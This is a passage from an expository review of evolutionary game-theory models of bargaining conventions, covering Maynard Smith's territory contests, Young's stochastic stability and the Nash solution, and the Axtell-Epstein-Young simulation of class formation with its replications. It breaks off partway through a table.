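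Bourgeois is far more common in nature, but the opposite convention, in which owners give way to intruders, is just as stable in this model and also brings everyone 30. Geritz repeats Maynard Smith's example of a social spider. When something drives one of these spiders from its hole, it runs into another spider's web, and the owner of that web runs off into a third. A single disturbance can set off a chain of moves.

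Maynard Smith and Parker omitted differences in strength and in the value of the territory to show that animals could settle contests by convention without them, not because they thought ownership was unrelated to either. Large enough differences rule out one of the two conventions. In Geritz's version with unequal strength and the values above, a convention that lets the weaker animal win is stable only if the stronger would win fewer than 62.5% of fights.

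Maynard Smith and Parker also assumed that the same animal is sometimes an owner and sometimes an intruder. Grafen showed that the convention can break down without this assumption. Suppose animals need a territory to reproduce, owners keep theirs for a long time and vacant ones are rare. An intruder that respects ownership will then probably never have offspring, so it has almost nothing to lose by fighting, even if the fight kills it. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It doesn't arise among speckled wood butterflies, which compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor. Patches disappear and new ones form within hours, so a butterfly without one has a good chance of finding one soon.

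The desperado effect does not carry over directly to the demand game, because a tenant who always gets 30 loses that 30 by holding out for more, however permanent the arrangement. Fixed roles are therefore less of a threat to an unequal bargain than to a convention that gives the losers nothing. But as the smaller share approaches the disagreement payoff, the people receiving it have less to lose, and their position becomes more like that of Grafen's intruders.

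### Unequal bargains, equal lifetimes

Individual contests in Maynard Smith and Parker's model are unequal, but the animals all have the same prospects overall, like the people who bought houses half the time and sold them half the time. A coin toss can assign roles in the same way. If two members of a single population toss a coin before every bargain, and by convention the winner demands 70 and the loser 30, everyone again averages 50 in the long run.

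Selten's theorem covers this case because the two agents always hold different roles and both know who won the toss. An agent who demanded 50 in both roles would get 50 after winning the toss and nothing after losing it, an average of 25. Agents who switch roles can therefore maintain an unequal convention as long as they can respond to their current role.

Skyrms's remedy of making individuals more likely to meet others with the same strategy would not upset this convention either. Fair dealers could invade the mixed population because its members wasted so much of the resource, but followers of the coin toss waste nothing and average 50. A fair dealer who met other fair dealers half the time would average only 37.5.

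*The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games* (Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund, 1989) analyses how such conventions form when each role has two possible actions. In its model, an individual holds one role with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*. The same equations apply whether individuals change roles, as when children become parents, or keep one role for life, as males and females mostly do. In the hawk–dove game, where injury lowers fitness more than winning the territory raises it, almost every starting point leads to one of the two opposite conventions.

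In the basic version of this model, offspring inherit their habits for both roles together. The three researchers also let the two habits recombine, much as a person might copy one neighbour's way of buying and another's way of selling. The population then comes to behave like two separate populations, one for each role. So the starting shares of groups A and B could equally describe how a single population behaves after winning and after losing the toss. If each habit spreads according to what it earns in its own role, the arithmetic is the same, and the population settles on 70 for the winner and 30 for the loser.

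Many real differences between people lie between a coin toss and lifelong membership of a group. Watkins and Smead, in a review of O'Connor's 2019 book *The Origins of Unfairness*, modelled a population in which two people do well only if they take different jobs, one paying three times as much as the other. O'Connor uses games of this type to represent the division between paid work and housework. Watkins and Smead let people decide who does which job by gender, by eye colour (with three colours) or by height. Only height can settle the matter in every meeting, because no two people in the model are equally tall. Yet of 1,000 simulated populations, 45% came to use eye colour, 29.6% gender and 25.3% height, with the outcome depending on where each population started.

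In this model everyone imitates everyone else, so a man also copies the rule for what a woman should do, although he never acts on it. Role-dependent behaviour can therefore spread through a whole population even when nobody changes roles.

Height is an intermediate case because the same person is taller than some partners and shorter than others. Suppose the taller person always took 70 in the demand game and the shorter person took 30. Someone who is the taller partner in a fraction *f* of bargains would average 30 + 40*f*. A person of median height would average 50, a person taller than 90% of the population 66, and a person shorter than 90% of it 34. Lifetime inequality depends on how unevenly each person's bargains are divided between the two roles.

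Roles can be visible or hidden, and changing or permanent. A role is hidden here if all agents draw partners from one pool and neither agent can respond to the role, as with a blood group that nobody knows. With demands of 70, 50 and 30, the four combinations allow the following stable outcomes.

| Role | Do individuals change roles? | Split in each bargain | Average share over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
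| Hidden | No | 50–50, or a fractious mixture of High and Low demands | 50 each, or 30 each in the mixture |
| Hidden | Yes | 50–50, or a fractious mixture of High and Low demands | 50 each, or 30 each in the mixture |
| Visible | Yes, equally often | 50–50, or 70–30 in favour of one role | 50 each |
| Visible | No | 50–50, or 70–30 in favour of one role | 50 each, or 70 for one side and 30 for the other |

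The claim that exchanging roles leads to equality combines two separate effects. When roles are visible, an unequal split can last without waste. The inequality then adds up over individuals' lives if they keep the same role, and averages out if they switch.

Unequal splits also average out only over many bargains of similar size. After ten coin tosses, about a third of people would still average more than 56 or less than 44. Winning the toss over a bicycle does not make up for losing the toss over a house. Young proved that mixing roles favours the equal split even within single bargains, but only in the very long run, after rare errors have had time to overturn one convention after another.

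## Which split do two fixed groups settle on in the very long run?

In the models described so far, a population's starting point determines which convention it reaches, and it then stays there. Young's *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993) removes this dependence by letting agents make occasional mistakes, which eventually overturn every convention. The model's two groups never exchange roles, but if their members are alike, they share equally almost all the time in the very long run. Fixed roles alone therefore do not produce inequality over that time span, and an unequal division can be the usual one only if the groups differ.

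### A shared record of past bargains

Suppose the two groups are landlords and tenants who divide harvests. In each period, one randomly chosen landlord and one randomly chosen tenant play the demand game once. Both demands go into a record of the last 100 bargains, and the oldest entry drops out. Before making a demand, the landlord looks at what tenants demanded in a random sample of the record, say 35 bargains, and picks the demand that would have earned the most on average against them. The tenant does the same with a sample of landlords' demands. Either may also make an error, with a small probability ε.

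Everyone in this model draws on the experience of the whole community, whereas agents in Axtell and colleagues' model remember only their own opponents. Nobody plans ahead or tries to influence what later bargainers will expect. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) defends this assumption for large populations, where one person can rarely change the course of events within a reasonable time. He makes an exception for villages and other small groups, where a respected elder might have that influence.

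If every entry in the record shows landlords demanding 70 and tenants 30, every sample shows those demands too, so without errors both sides repeat them forever. The same is true of any other pair of positive demands that adds up to the whole harvest. Young proved that without errors the two groups always reach one of these conventions, whatever the initial record, as long as nobody samples too much of it. *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (Agastya 1994) restates this condition as each agent seeing less than half of the record.

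Partial samples matter because they let one side change its demand while the other doesn't. Agents who all saw the complete record could keep changing their demands together and never settle. Suppose landlords and tenants have both demanded 70 for the last 35 bargains, and every bargain has failed. If both sides draw only those bargains, both now ask for 30, and they waste part of every harvest for as long as this continues. But some tenants will eventually draw mostly the landlords' recent demands for 30 and ask for 70. If landlords meanwhile draw the tenants' older demands for 70, they keep asking for 30, and a convention has begun.

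### How many errors bring down a convention

When players can demand 30, 50 or 70, the conventions are the game's three strict equilibria. Young compares them by counting how many errors it takes to leave each one.

Under the convention that gives landlords 70, a landlord may find that a fraction *p* of the tenants in their sample asked for 50. Demanding 70 then earns the landlord 70 × (1 − *p*) on average, while demanding 50 earns 50 for certain. The two are equal when *p* is 2/7, and the landlord does better to demand 50 when *p* is higher.

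Now suppose both sides get 50, and a fraction *p* of the landlords in a tenant's sample asked for 70. Demanding 50 gives the tenant an expected 50 × (1 − *p*), while demanding 30 guarantees 30. The tenant lowers the demand to 30 only when *p* reaches 2/5. The other ways of leaving each convention require more errors.

| Convention | Errors | Reply that changes | Share of the sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
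| Landlords 70, tenants 30 | Tenants demand 50 | Landlords go from 70 to 50 | 2/7 (29%) |
| Landlords 70, tenants 30 | Landlords demand 30 | Tenants go from 30 to 70 | 3/7 (43%) |
| Landlords 70, tenants 30 | Tenants demand 70 | Landlords go from 70 to 30 | 4/7 (57%) |
| Landlords 70, tenants 30 | Landlords demand 50 | Tenants go from 30 to 50 | 3/5 (60%) |
| Both 50 | One side demands 70 | The other side goes from 50 to 30 | 2/5 (40%) |
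| Both 50 | One side demands 30 | The other side goes from 50 to 70 | 5/7 (71%) |

The better-off side gives way more easily because it has more to lose if bargaining fails. A landlord who holds out for 70 risks losing 70 to keep an extra 20, while a tenant who holds out for 50 risks only 50 for the same 20.

Two sevenths of a sample of 35 is 10 errors, and two fifths is 14. After 10 tenants have mistakenly asked for 50, a landlord whose sample includes all of them is indifferent between 70 and 50 and may choose 50. If later landlords draw the same entries, they may also choose 50. Soon the record contains enough landlords asking for 50 that tenants do best to ask for 50 too. These later steps require luck in who draws which sample, but no further errors. This luck doesn't become less likely as errors become rarer, so Young's method counts only the errors.

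The last step is to work out how easily the population can reach each convention from all the others. Every other convention gets one exit, chosen so that following the exits always leads to the target, and the errors along these exits are added up. (Such a set of exits is called a rooted tree.) The population can reach the equal split from each of the two unequal conventions with 10 errors, a total of 20. To reach the convention that favours landlords, it needs 10 errors to get from the convention that favours tenants to the equal split, and 14 more to get from there to the target, a total of 24. The convention that favours tenants also has a total of 24. The convention with the lowest total, here the equal split, is stochastically stable.

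The difference of four errors determines how strongly the long run favours equality. When errors are rare, the ratio of time spent at 70–30 to time spent at 50–50 is proportional to the fourth power of the error rate, ε⁴, so halving the error rate cuts the ratio to about a sixteenth. But rarer errors also make each convention last much longer, so a population that starts at 70–30 may stay there for a very long time.

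Young describes the resulting history as long periods without change, interrupted by sudden shifts. Communities that have no contact with each other can therefore follow different norms at the same time, even if they are otherwise alike. If a thousand separate villages behaved as the model describes, then after a very long time most would share equally and a few would not.

### When the worse-off side forces the change

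The sum of errors also favours equality in a related game where the pressure comes from the opposite side. In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young (1996) imagines men and women who each propose a rule for owning property in marriage: the husband owns everything, the wife owns everything, or they own it jointly. A sole owner gets 5, joint owners get 3 each, and a non-owner gets 1. If the two propose different rules, they get nothing.

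Where husbands own everything, a woman who proposes the usual rule gets 1. She does better to propose that wives own everything once more than a sixth of men have proposed it, because a one-in-six chance of 5 is worth as much as a five-in-six chance of 1. She switches to joint ownership only when a quarter of men propose it. Joint ownership is harder to displace, because either partner switches to the rule that makes them sole owner only when three eighths of the other sex propose it.

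The path of least resistance to universal joint ownership goes from one form of sole ownership to its opposite and then to joint ownership, with a total resistance of 1/6 + 1/4, or about 0.42. The lowest total resistance for making either form of sole ownership universal is 1/6 + 3/8, or about 0.54, so joint ownership is stochastically stable. The dissatisfied partner changes first here, having little to lose by trying something else, whereas the better-off agent usually changes first in the demand game.

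Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, trace this difference to the penalty for asking for too little. In the demand game, an agent who asks for less than it could have had still gets what it asked for, so conventions tend to break down because agents lower their demands. In the marriage game, any mismatch leaves both agents with nothing. The long-run division in such games also depends on whether agents deviate by accident or deliberately to get more.

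### The Nash bargaining solution

Three possible demands are too few to show how the stable division responds to differences between the groups. Suppose instead that agents can demand any multiple of a small step δ, and that a landlord values a share *x* at *u*(*x*), with *u*(0) = 0. The landlord gives up one step when the fraction of tenants asking for one step too much reaches

[*u*(*x*) − *u*(*x* − δ)] / *u*(*x*).

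The top of the fraction is what the landlord loses by making a small concession, and the bottom is what the landlord would lose if bargaining failed. If the landlord cares only about the amount, so that *u*(*x*) = *x*, the fraction is δ/*x*. With steps of 20, this again gives 2/7 for an agent who gets 70 and 2/5 for one who gets 50.

As the landlord's share grows, this fraction falls, and the tenant's fraction rises. The hardest division to overturn is the one at which neither side is much easier to move than the other. When the steps are very small and the samples equally large, this happens where

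*u*′(*x*)/*u*(*x*) = *v*′(1 − *x*)/*v*(1 − *x*),

with *v* standing for the tenant's valuation and *u*′ and *v*′ for what a little more would be worth to each side. The same equation identifies the division that maximises the product *u*(*x*) × *v*(1 − *x*).

John Nash had proposed that division in 1950 on quite different grounds. He listed properties that a reasonable settlement between two bargainers should have and showed that only one settlement has them all. In its general form, this Nash bargaining solution maximises

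[*u*(*x*) − *u*(*d*₁)] × [*v*(1 − *x*) − *v*(*d*₂)],

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the disagreement payoffs. If both are zero, this reduces to the simpler product. Nash's bargainers know each other's preferences. Young's agents know nothing about the other side except some of its past demands, and still come close to the same division.

The formula confirms that fixed roles alone create no inequality. If landlords and tenants value shares the same way and draw samples of the same size, the product is largest at one half. Khan (2018), in *Expected Utility Preferences versus Prospect Theory Preferences in Bargaining*, obtains the same corollary from a version of the model in which agents sample only the previous period's demands. An unequal convention between identical groups can still last a very long time, but over the long run landlords are favoured no more of the time than tenants.

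### What costs a group part of its share

A difference in risk aversion between the groups is one thing that affects the split. Suppose landlords value a share at its size, but tenants value it at its square root. A tenant would then be equally happy with a guaranteed quarter of the harvest and a coin toss for all or nothing. If agents can demand any whole percentage, a tenant used to getting 50 would settle for 49 once about 1% of landlords asked for 51, whereas a landlord would do so only once 2% of tenants asked for 51.

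The equal split therefore tends to shift in the landlords' favour. At 67–33 the two sides are almost equally hard to move, with landlords giving way at 1.49% and tenants at 1.53%. At every other division, the lower of the two figures is no higher than 1.49%. Landlords get two thirds of the harvest in the long run because tenants are more afraid of ending up with nothing, and this happens even if nobody threatens the tenants or knows that they are cautious.

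A group also gets a larger share if its members sample more past bargains. In the game with three demands, an agent who gets half lowers its demand when two fifths of its sample shows the other side asking for 70. That takes four errors by landlords if a tenant samples 10 bargains, and eight errors by tenants if a landlord samples 20. Young's general formula accounts for this by raising each side's valuation to the power of its sample size before multiplying the two. For groups that care only about the amount, shares are then proportional to sample sizes, so landlords who see twice as many past bargains as tenants end up with two thirds.

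If members of a group draw samples of different sizes, the smallest sample matters most. A few high demands by landlords can persuade the worst-informed tenant to ask for less. If that tenant then happens to bargain many times in a row, landlords see the lower demands and begin to expect them from everyone. In a village with a thousand tenants such a run is extremely unlikely, but Young's method ignores this because the run involves no further errors. This is a reason not to take the exact prediction literally for large groups, though a poorly informed member can plausibly weaken a small one.

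In a 2014 laboratory experiment described in Young's review, Gallo tested the effect of information. Six buyers bargained for 50 rounds with a computer programmed to behave like Young's sellers. Each bargain divided 17 tokens, an odd number that ruled out an exact half. In one network, every buyer had four neighbours and saw eight of the seller's recent demands. In the other, five buyers were connected only to a sixth, so they saw two demands each while the buyer in the middle saw ten. The computer always sampled eight demands. In the final ten rounds, buyers in the first network demanded about 10% more than those in the second, as the theory predicts.

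The experiment supports the idea that information helps a group, but not specifically that the worst-informed member sets its share, because the second network lowered the average sample, from eight to a little over three, as well as the smallest one. The effect was also much smaller than the formula for large samples suggests. With some buyers seeing only two demands, buyers should have ended up far below half, yet they got at least 9 of the 17 tokens in every trial that settled on a norm (11 of 13). The buyers knew how the computer chose its demands, so some may have held out, expecting it to adapt.

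### Persistent, patient and clever bargainers

In Young's model, nobody gets what two demands leave unclaimed. Agastya changed this by giving each side, on top of its demand, a fixed fraction of the remainder, which he calls its perseverance. Persistent bargainers get less in the long run, even though they collect more than they asked for whenever a single bargain leaves a remainder.

Suppose tenants collect half of any unclaimed remainder and landlords none, and both groups currently get 50. If a tenant asks for only 30 while the landlord asks for 50, the tenant gets 30 plus half of the unclaimed 20, or 40 in total, and so loses 10 instead of 20. Because the loss is smaller, tenants lower their demand to 30 once a quarter of landlords ask for 70, whereas it would take two fifths if tenants got no share of the remainder. With only three possible demands, this is enough to make 70–30 in favour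 of landlords the stochastically stable convention. When the possible demands are separated by very small steps, tenants end up with one third.

In Agastya's general formula, each side's bargaining weight is its sample size multiplied by the fraction of the remainder it does not collect. His proof assumes that errors miss a best reply by only one step. This excludes the larger errors that Young allows, but keeps the two kinds that matter most to the argument, asking for slightly too much and slightly too little.

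In *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, Robles (2003) adds a preference for earlier payoffs to a version of Young's model. He finds that the weight each side gives to the future becomes its bargaining weight, so patience helps.

Khan gave one group the preferences described by prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and kept standard preferences for the other. Exaggerating small probabilities reduces a group's share, as one would expect if a few high demands in a sample look more threatening than they are. Judging each outcome against a reference point taken from the sample increases the share. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, has no additional effect. Whether the group gains or loses overall depends on which of the first two effects is stronger.

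Saez-Marti and Weibull (1998), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, let some agents think one step further. A clever landlord looks at what landlords have been demanding, works out how a tenant would reply, and makes the best demand against that reply. Thinking ahead is an advantage in some cases, but if everyone is equally well informed, the Nash bargaining solution is still the only long-run outcome.

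The number of errors needed to overturn the equal split suggests why the amount of information matters. Suppose both sides have been getting 50, and a clever landlord samples 35 bargains in which 14 landlords mistakenly asked for 70. He foresees that a tenant might settle for 30, so he asks for 70 straight away. Foresight has not made the equal split easier to overturn, because an ordinary tenant who also samples 35 bargains would give way after the same 14 errors. If the clever landlord sampled only 10 bargains, four errors would be enough to start the change. In *Clever agents in adaptive learning*, Matros extends the analysis to two-player games in general and finds that clever agents do not change which set of strategies the population settles on, as long as some agents remain ordinary.

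### What happens when the groups mix

All these advantages depend on a difference between the people on the two sides. Young also proved that if there is some mixing between the populations, the stochastically stable division is fifty-fifty, even when agents differ in how they value shares and how much they know. Mixing means that the same people are sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, as when a farmer lets out one field and rents another. Agastya notes that the result still holds under his change to the model, so mixing also removes the disadvantage that persistent bargainers face.

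With mixing, farmers still know which role they have. A farmer letting a field looks up what tenants have demanded, and one renting a field looks up what landlords have demanded. A convention of 70 for landlords and 30 for tenants would still sustain itself if nobody made errors, much like the convention based on a coin toss. But mixing changes how many errors it takes to overturn the 70/30 convention.

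If the bold landlords and cautious tenants who settled on 67–33 all occasionally bargain on the other side, some people in the landlord's position will be cautious. At 67–33, a cautious landlord gives way once about 0.75% of tenants ask for one point too much, half the 1.49% it takes to move a bold one. A cautious tenant still holds out until 1.53% of landlords do the same. The landlords' side is now easier to move, so the division tends to shift back towards equality. At 50–50, the most easily moved person on either side gives way at about 1%. At any other division, someone on one side gives way at a lower percentage.

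By the same reasoning, the equal split becomes stable only if the people whose caution or ignorance weakens their own side also spend some time on the other one. If bold landlords sometimes rent but cautious tenants never let, the division stays at 67–33, because everyone in the landlord's position is still bold and the most easily moved tenants are the same as before. If instead cautious tenants sometimes let but bold landlords never rent, both sides include cautious people and the equal split becomes stable. When the two groups are already alike, mixing does not change the stable division, because they share equally in the long run anyway.

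In the limit of very rare errors, how often people change sides does not matter, as long as they sometimes do. If only one landlord in a thousand is cautious, it takes a long run of coincidences for cautious landlords to bargain often enough to change what tenants expect. Young's method counts only errors, so it ignores how unlikely those coincidences are. In a real population they could easily be less likely than the few extra errors it would take to move the bold landlords. The less people mix, the rarer errors must be before the equal split prevails, and the longer the population then takes to reach it.

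## How do meaningless tags produce classes, and how long do classes last?

Young's theorems describe where a population spends most of its time once errors have had the chance to overturn every convention, which could take longer than any society has existed. Axtell, Epstein and Young built a simulation, published as a working paper in 2000 and a book chapter in 2001, to see what happens before then. Their agents start with no customs or classes and differ only in a tag, such as dark or light skin. In some runs, the two groups come to share equally. In others, accidents in the early bargaining lead one group to take 70% of nearly every bargain with the other after little more than two hundred rounds.

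### A separate record for each tag

In each period of the simulation, an agent plays the three-demand game once on average, with a randomly drawn partner. Agents usually make the best reply to the demands they remember, but at a fixed error rate they pick a demand at random. In the version with tags, each agent also remembers whether its past opponents were dark or light, and it consults only its memories of opponents with the same tag as its current one. If it has no such memories, it picks a demand at random.

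Suppose a light agent remembers that dark opponents mostly demanded High and light opponents always demanded Medium. It will demand Low from the next dark agent and Medium from the next light one. Every agent makes the same calculation, and none favours its own group or believes that either group deserves more.

Under this rule, a small chance imbalance can grow. If light agents happen to demand Low a little too often at first, dark agents remember this and demand High from them more often. Light agents remember those High demands and demand Low even more often. No such division can become stable within a group, because everyone in it has the same tag.

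### Runs without tags

Axtell and colleagues first ran the model without tags, using 100 agents with a memory of ten and an error rate of 0.2. The agents started with random memories, close to the point where all three demands had the same expected payoff. After 80 periods, most agents expected Medium and demanded it. From a different starting point, the population was in a fractious state after 150 periods, with agents demanding High or Low and hardly ever Medium. The average share in that state was about a quarter of the resource, half of what agents get under the equal split.

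This fractious state lasted for more than a billion periods. An agent who remembers only High and Low demands never does best by demanding Medium, because High would succeed against the same opponents and bring 70 instead of 50. Medium can therefore return only through errors. Even so, no upper class forms, because agents switch between High and Low as their memories change.

### Four histories with tags

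Axtell and colleagues ran the tagged model with 50 dark and 50 light agents, a memory of 20 and an error rate of 0.2. They changed only the random starting memories between runs and describe four of the results.

| Period | Among dark agents | Among light agents | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Equal split | Equal split | Equal split |
| 150 | Equal split | Fractious | Equal split |
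| 225 | Equal split | Equal split | Dark 70, light 30 |
| 260 | Equal split | Fractious | Dark 70, light 30 |

About half of an agent's partners share its tag, so the gap in total income is smaller than the gap in a single bargain between the groups. Ignoring errors, dark agents in the third history average 60 and light agents average 40. In the fourth, light agents get about 30 whether they bargain with each other or with dark agents, which is half the dark agents' average.

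Axtell and colleagues found the fourth history the most interesting, and describe it as a unified elite oppressing a divided underclass. They were disturbed that such a bad result could arise when every agent was making its best reply. But the elite does not cause the division. Agents use separate memories for bargains within their group and bargains with the other group, so what dark agents demand from light ones has no influence on what light agents demand from each other. In the second history, the light agents were just as divided even though they shared equally with the dark ones.

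These four runs show what can happen, but Axtell and colleagues do not report how often each result occurred.

### Equality in the long run, classes in the meantime

Axtell and colleagues show by counting errors, as Young did for landlords and tenants, that equality both within and between groups is the only stochastically stable state of their model. The result requires long memories, a population that is large compared with the length of memory, and rare errors. People sometimes mistakenly cite the model as proof that societies with visible groups end up discriminating. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) correctly states that equal sharing prevails in the model in the long run and that discriminatory norms are "metastable", meaning they can last a long time but not forever.

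Axtell and colleagues measured how long a population without tags takes to reach its long-run state. They started ten agents in the fractious state, with an error rate of 0.1, and counted the periods until at least 90% of every agent's memories were of Medium. This took more than 100,000 periods on average with a memory of 13, and on the order of a million with a memory of 18. If each agent bargained once a day, a million periods would be about 2,700 years. The time also grew exponentially with the number of agents.

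They call this broken ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the share of time it spends in each state, over unlimited time, does not depend on where it started. The model is ergodic because errors can eventually take the population from any state to any other. Ergodicity is "broken" when the population is almost certain to remain in one region for the whole time span of interest. If the chance of leaving the fractious state is one in a million per period, a society that starts there and lasts 500 periods has a 0.05% chance of ever leaving. Its starting point therefore decides the outcome, even though it would not matter over unlimited time.

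Simulation was the only practical way to get these numbers. Even if one ignores the order of memories, an agent who remembers ten demands can be in any of 66 states. Ten such agents can be in about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations of states, far too many for a direct calculation.

All of these waiting times are for leaving the fractious state. Axtell and colleagues did not estimate how long it takes to leave discriminatory regimes, although they say in their introduction that they did. Later in the paper, they explain that exits from the class state were too rare to study systematically, even with settings that should have made change easy (ten agents of each tag, a memory of ten and an error rate of 0.1). Leaving the fractious state had taken only about a thousand periods on average. They left the expected duration of classes as an open problem.

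The payoffs suggest why classes are much harder to leave than the fractious state. In the fractious state, an agent who remembers four Lows, three Mediums and three Highs does best to demand Medium. Three mistaken Medium demands by its opponents can therefore be enough to make it switch, and each Medium demand it then makes enters the memory of another agent who may be just as close to switching.

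A dark agent in the class state also stops demanding High once three of its last ten light opponents have asked for Medium. But the light agents it then meets remember almost only High demands. A light agent does better asking for Low until at least six of its last ten dark opponents have demanded Medium, so it keeps asking for Low. Those Low demands push the mistaken Medium demands out of the dark agents' memories, and the dark agents return to High. The light group would respond only if most of the dark group switched to Medium at about the same time.

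Axtell and colleagues also point out that their agents draw partners from the whole society. If people mostly dealt with a few neighbours, a small neighbourhood could switch to the equal split with far fewer errors, and the wait might depend much less on population size.

### Do classes form without a push?

Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues (2011), in *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, rebuilt the simulation from the published description. They confirmed that the population can settle into either the equal split or the fractious state, and that the time needed to leave the fractious state rises steeply with memory. (They also varied the size of the demands, but give contradictory accounts of the effect. In one passage the wait is longer when the demands are further apart, and in their conclusion it is longer when Low brings more, which puts them closer together.)

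They had much more trouble producing classes. With 100 agents and a memory of 20, as in the original runs, discrimination between the groups never appeared. They contacted Axtell to check that they were using the same decision rule. Discrimination appeared when they reduced the population to ten agents of each tag and the memory to five, with an error rate of 0.05.

The starting memories may account for part of the difference. Poza and colleagues filled them with random demands. Against equal numbers of Low, Medium and High demands, the average payoff is 33 for Medium, 30 for Low and 23 for High, so Medium begins with an advantage. The three have equal average payoffs only when about 43% of remembered demands are Low, 17% Medium and 40% High, and Axtell and colleagues started at least one of their untagged runs near that mixture. Long memories and large groups also keep the remembered demands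 close to an even mixture, which makes the accidents that start a class system less likely.

Discrimination became much more common when Poza and colleagues gave their agents a simpler rule, which was to make the best reply to the demand they remembered most often. An agent that remembers four Lows, three Mediums and three Highs demands Medium under the original rule. Under the simpler rule, it assumes its next opponent will demand Low, so it demands High. Agents demand Medium for about 46% of all possible mixtures of memories under the original rule, but for only a third under the simpler one.

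Poza and colleagues also started agents with empty memories that filled one bargain at a time. Each agent makes one random demand. After that, an agent who has seen Low asks for High, and one who has seen High asks for Low. Two thirds of agents therefore begin by avoiding Medium, and the population takes longer to reach the equal split.

Weisbuch's (2017) reconstruction, *Persistence of discrimination*, raises a stronger doubt about whether classes arise by accident. It replaces the memory of opponents' demands with a memory of the agent's own earnings. Each agent has a preference score for each of the three demands. After a bargain, all the scores shrink by 5%, and the agent adds what it has just earned to the score of the demand it made. It chooses its next demand with probability proportional to exp(β*J*), where *J* is the demand's score and β determines how strongly the agent favours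 the demand with the highest score.

With tags, this model also has a class state in which one group always demands High and the other always demands Low. It lasts even longer than in Axtell and colleagues' model, because agents experiment less as they become used to a demand, whereas the error rate in the original stays the same however long a convention has lasted. If the whole resource counts as 1, an agent who always gets 0.3 ends up with a score of 0.3/0.05 = 6 for Low. With β = 2 and the other two scores close to zero, that agent tries something else only about once in 80,000 bargains. Weisbuch therefore describes the class state as a true resting point of the process, whereas Axtell and colleagues had found it to be temporary.

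But Weisbuch's agents reached the class state only if one group was already inclined to demand High at the start. Weisbuch concludes that learning can strengthen and sustain discrimination but does not create it among equals. He suggests that real class systems often began with wars and invasions.

Weisbuch used 100 agents of each tag, so chance differences between the groups would mostly have averaged out. That fits Poza and colleagues' finding that classes appeared by themselves in small groups with short memories. The replications give much stronger support to the claim that classes last than to the claim that they arise from nothing. In a large population, a class system probably needs an initial push, but it can last long after the agents have forgotten that push.

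Weisbuch also looked for the fractious state, in which individuals keep switching between High and Low, and reported that it never occurred. Populations without tags could still settle into a lasting mixture in which some agents always demanded High and others always Low, so many bargains failed. Weisbuch suspected that the constant error rate in the original model caused the switching. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Axtell and colleagues show that a population whose memories contain only High and Low would stay in the fractious state even without errors. Their agents switch because they respond to what their latest opponents demanded.

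### Different rules in different neighbourhoods

Poza, Santos and colleagues (2011), in *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices*, placed 100 tagged agents on a grid, where each bargained only with its eight neighbours. The agents used the simpler decision rule, with a memory of ten and an error rate of 0.01. In 81% of 10,000 runs, the whole population settled into one of the patterns known from random pairing. In about another 8%, groups of agents cut off from others with the same tag settled into patterns of their own.

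In many of the remaining runs, connected neighbourhoods kept different patterns. Agents on the border between two neighbourhoods changed their demands depending on whom they had met recently. They bargained more often with their own side, so they rarely spread the other side's pattern into it. Local bargaining may make it easier for one neighbourhood to abandon an unequal convention, as Axtell and colleagues expected, but it can also stop the change from spreading.

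In their replication, Poza and colleagues had found an extreme case of this. They put all the dark agents in one half of a grid and all the light agents in the other. The edges of the grid were joined, so the two halves met along two borders. In some runs, dark agents took 70 along one border and 30 along the other. The same tag can therefore mean "ask for more" in one place and "ask for less" in another, as one would expect if the tag itself has no meaning.

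### Inequality without tags

Fixed partners can produce unequal shares even without tags. Oliveira (2023), in *The emergence of social inequality*, seated 120 agents around a table, where each bargained only with the two agents next to it and had to make the same demand of both. The agents used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each agent estimated what every possible demand earned, adjusted its estimates after each bargain, and experimented less over time. Each started with one unit of wealth, and each pair divided a resource equal to their combined wealth.

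An equal split would have given everyone one unit. After 3,000 rounds the agents were dividing about 98% of the resource without waste, but almost all of them ended up with between 0.4 and 1.5 units. If demands alternated between 70 and 30 around the table, nothing would be wasted, and no agent would gain by changing its demand while the others kept theirs. Two neighbours who always meet have learned what to expect from each other, so they do not need a tag to know which of them gives way.

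Alexander and Skyrms found that fixed neighbours almost always led to the equal split. Their agents copied whichever neighbour earned the most, so an agent getting 30 next to a neighbour getting 70 would soon have demanded 70 too, and the unequal arrangement would have broken down. Oliveira's agents learn only from their own earnings. Whether fixed neighbours favour equality therefore depends on how agents learn.

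The inequality around Oliveira's table is between individuals, and no group as a whole does better than another. In other runs, Oliveira started with up to twelve classes of unequal wealth, so these runs can show how a hierarchy develops but not how one begins. When Oliveira moved agents up or down the hierarchy after every round according to their wealth, the average wealth of each class hardly changed, and the members of each class became more alike.

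Oliveira also simulated a society in which the top quarter of the classes chose at random only 5% of the time, while the bottom quarter always did. The rich gained a little and the poorest lost much more. Since the poorest agents could never act on what they had learned, their loss is weak evidence about bargaining itself. Oliveira found that a very unequal society can use its resources efficiently, and presents this as a stronger result than that of Axtell and colleagues. But in Axtell and colleagues' model, the class state with equal sharing inside each group also wastes resources only through errors.

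### Dividing what people have produced

In all these models the resource is simply there to divide, but people often bargain over something they have made together, perhaps with unequal effort. *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) therefore distinguishes inequality, where one side gets more, from inequity, where rewards do not match contributions.

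In their game, two agents first choose whether to shirk, work or toil, which leaves them free time worth 6, 5 or 4. If both shirk, or one shirks and the other merely works, the project fails and they have only their free time. Otherwise they produce a resource of 10, and each demands 4, 5 or 6 of it. If the demands are too high, neither gets any. An agent's payoff is its free time plus its share.

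Cochran and O'Connor followed two identical groups from 100 million random starting points. Agents bargained with members of the other group and imitated successful members of their own, according to the replicator dynamics. Every run ended in one of the five kinds of convention below. In a second version, agents could also base their demands on how hard their partner had worked.

| Convention between the groups | Total payoffs | Equitable? | Demands fixed in advance | Demands can depend on partner's effort |
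|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work, and each gets 5 | 10, 10 | Yes | 20.0% | 31.4% |
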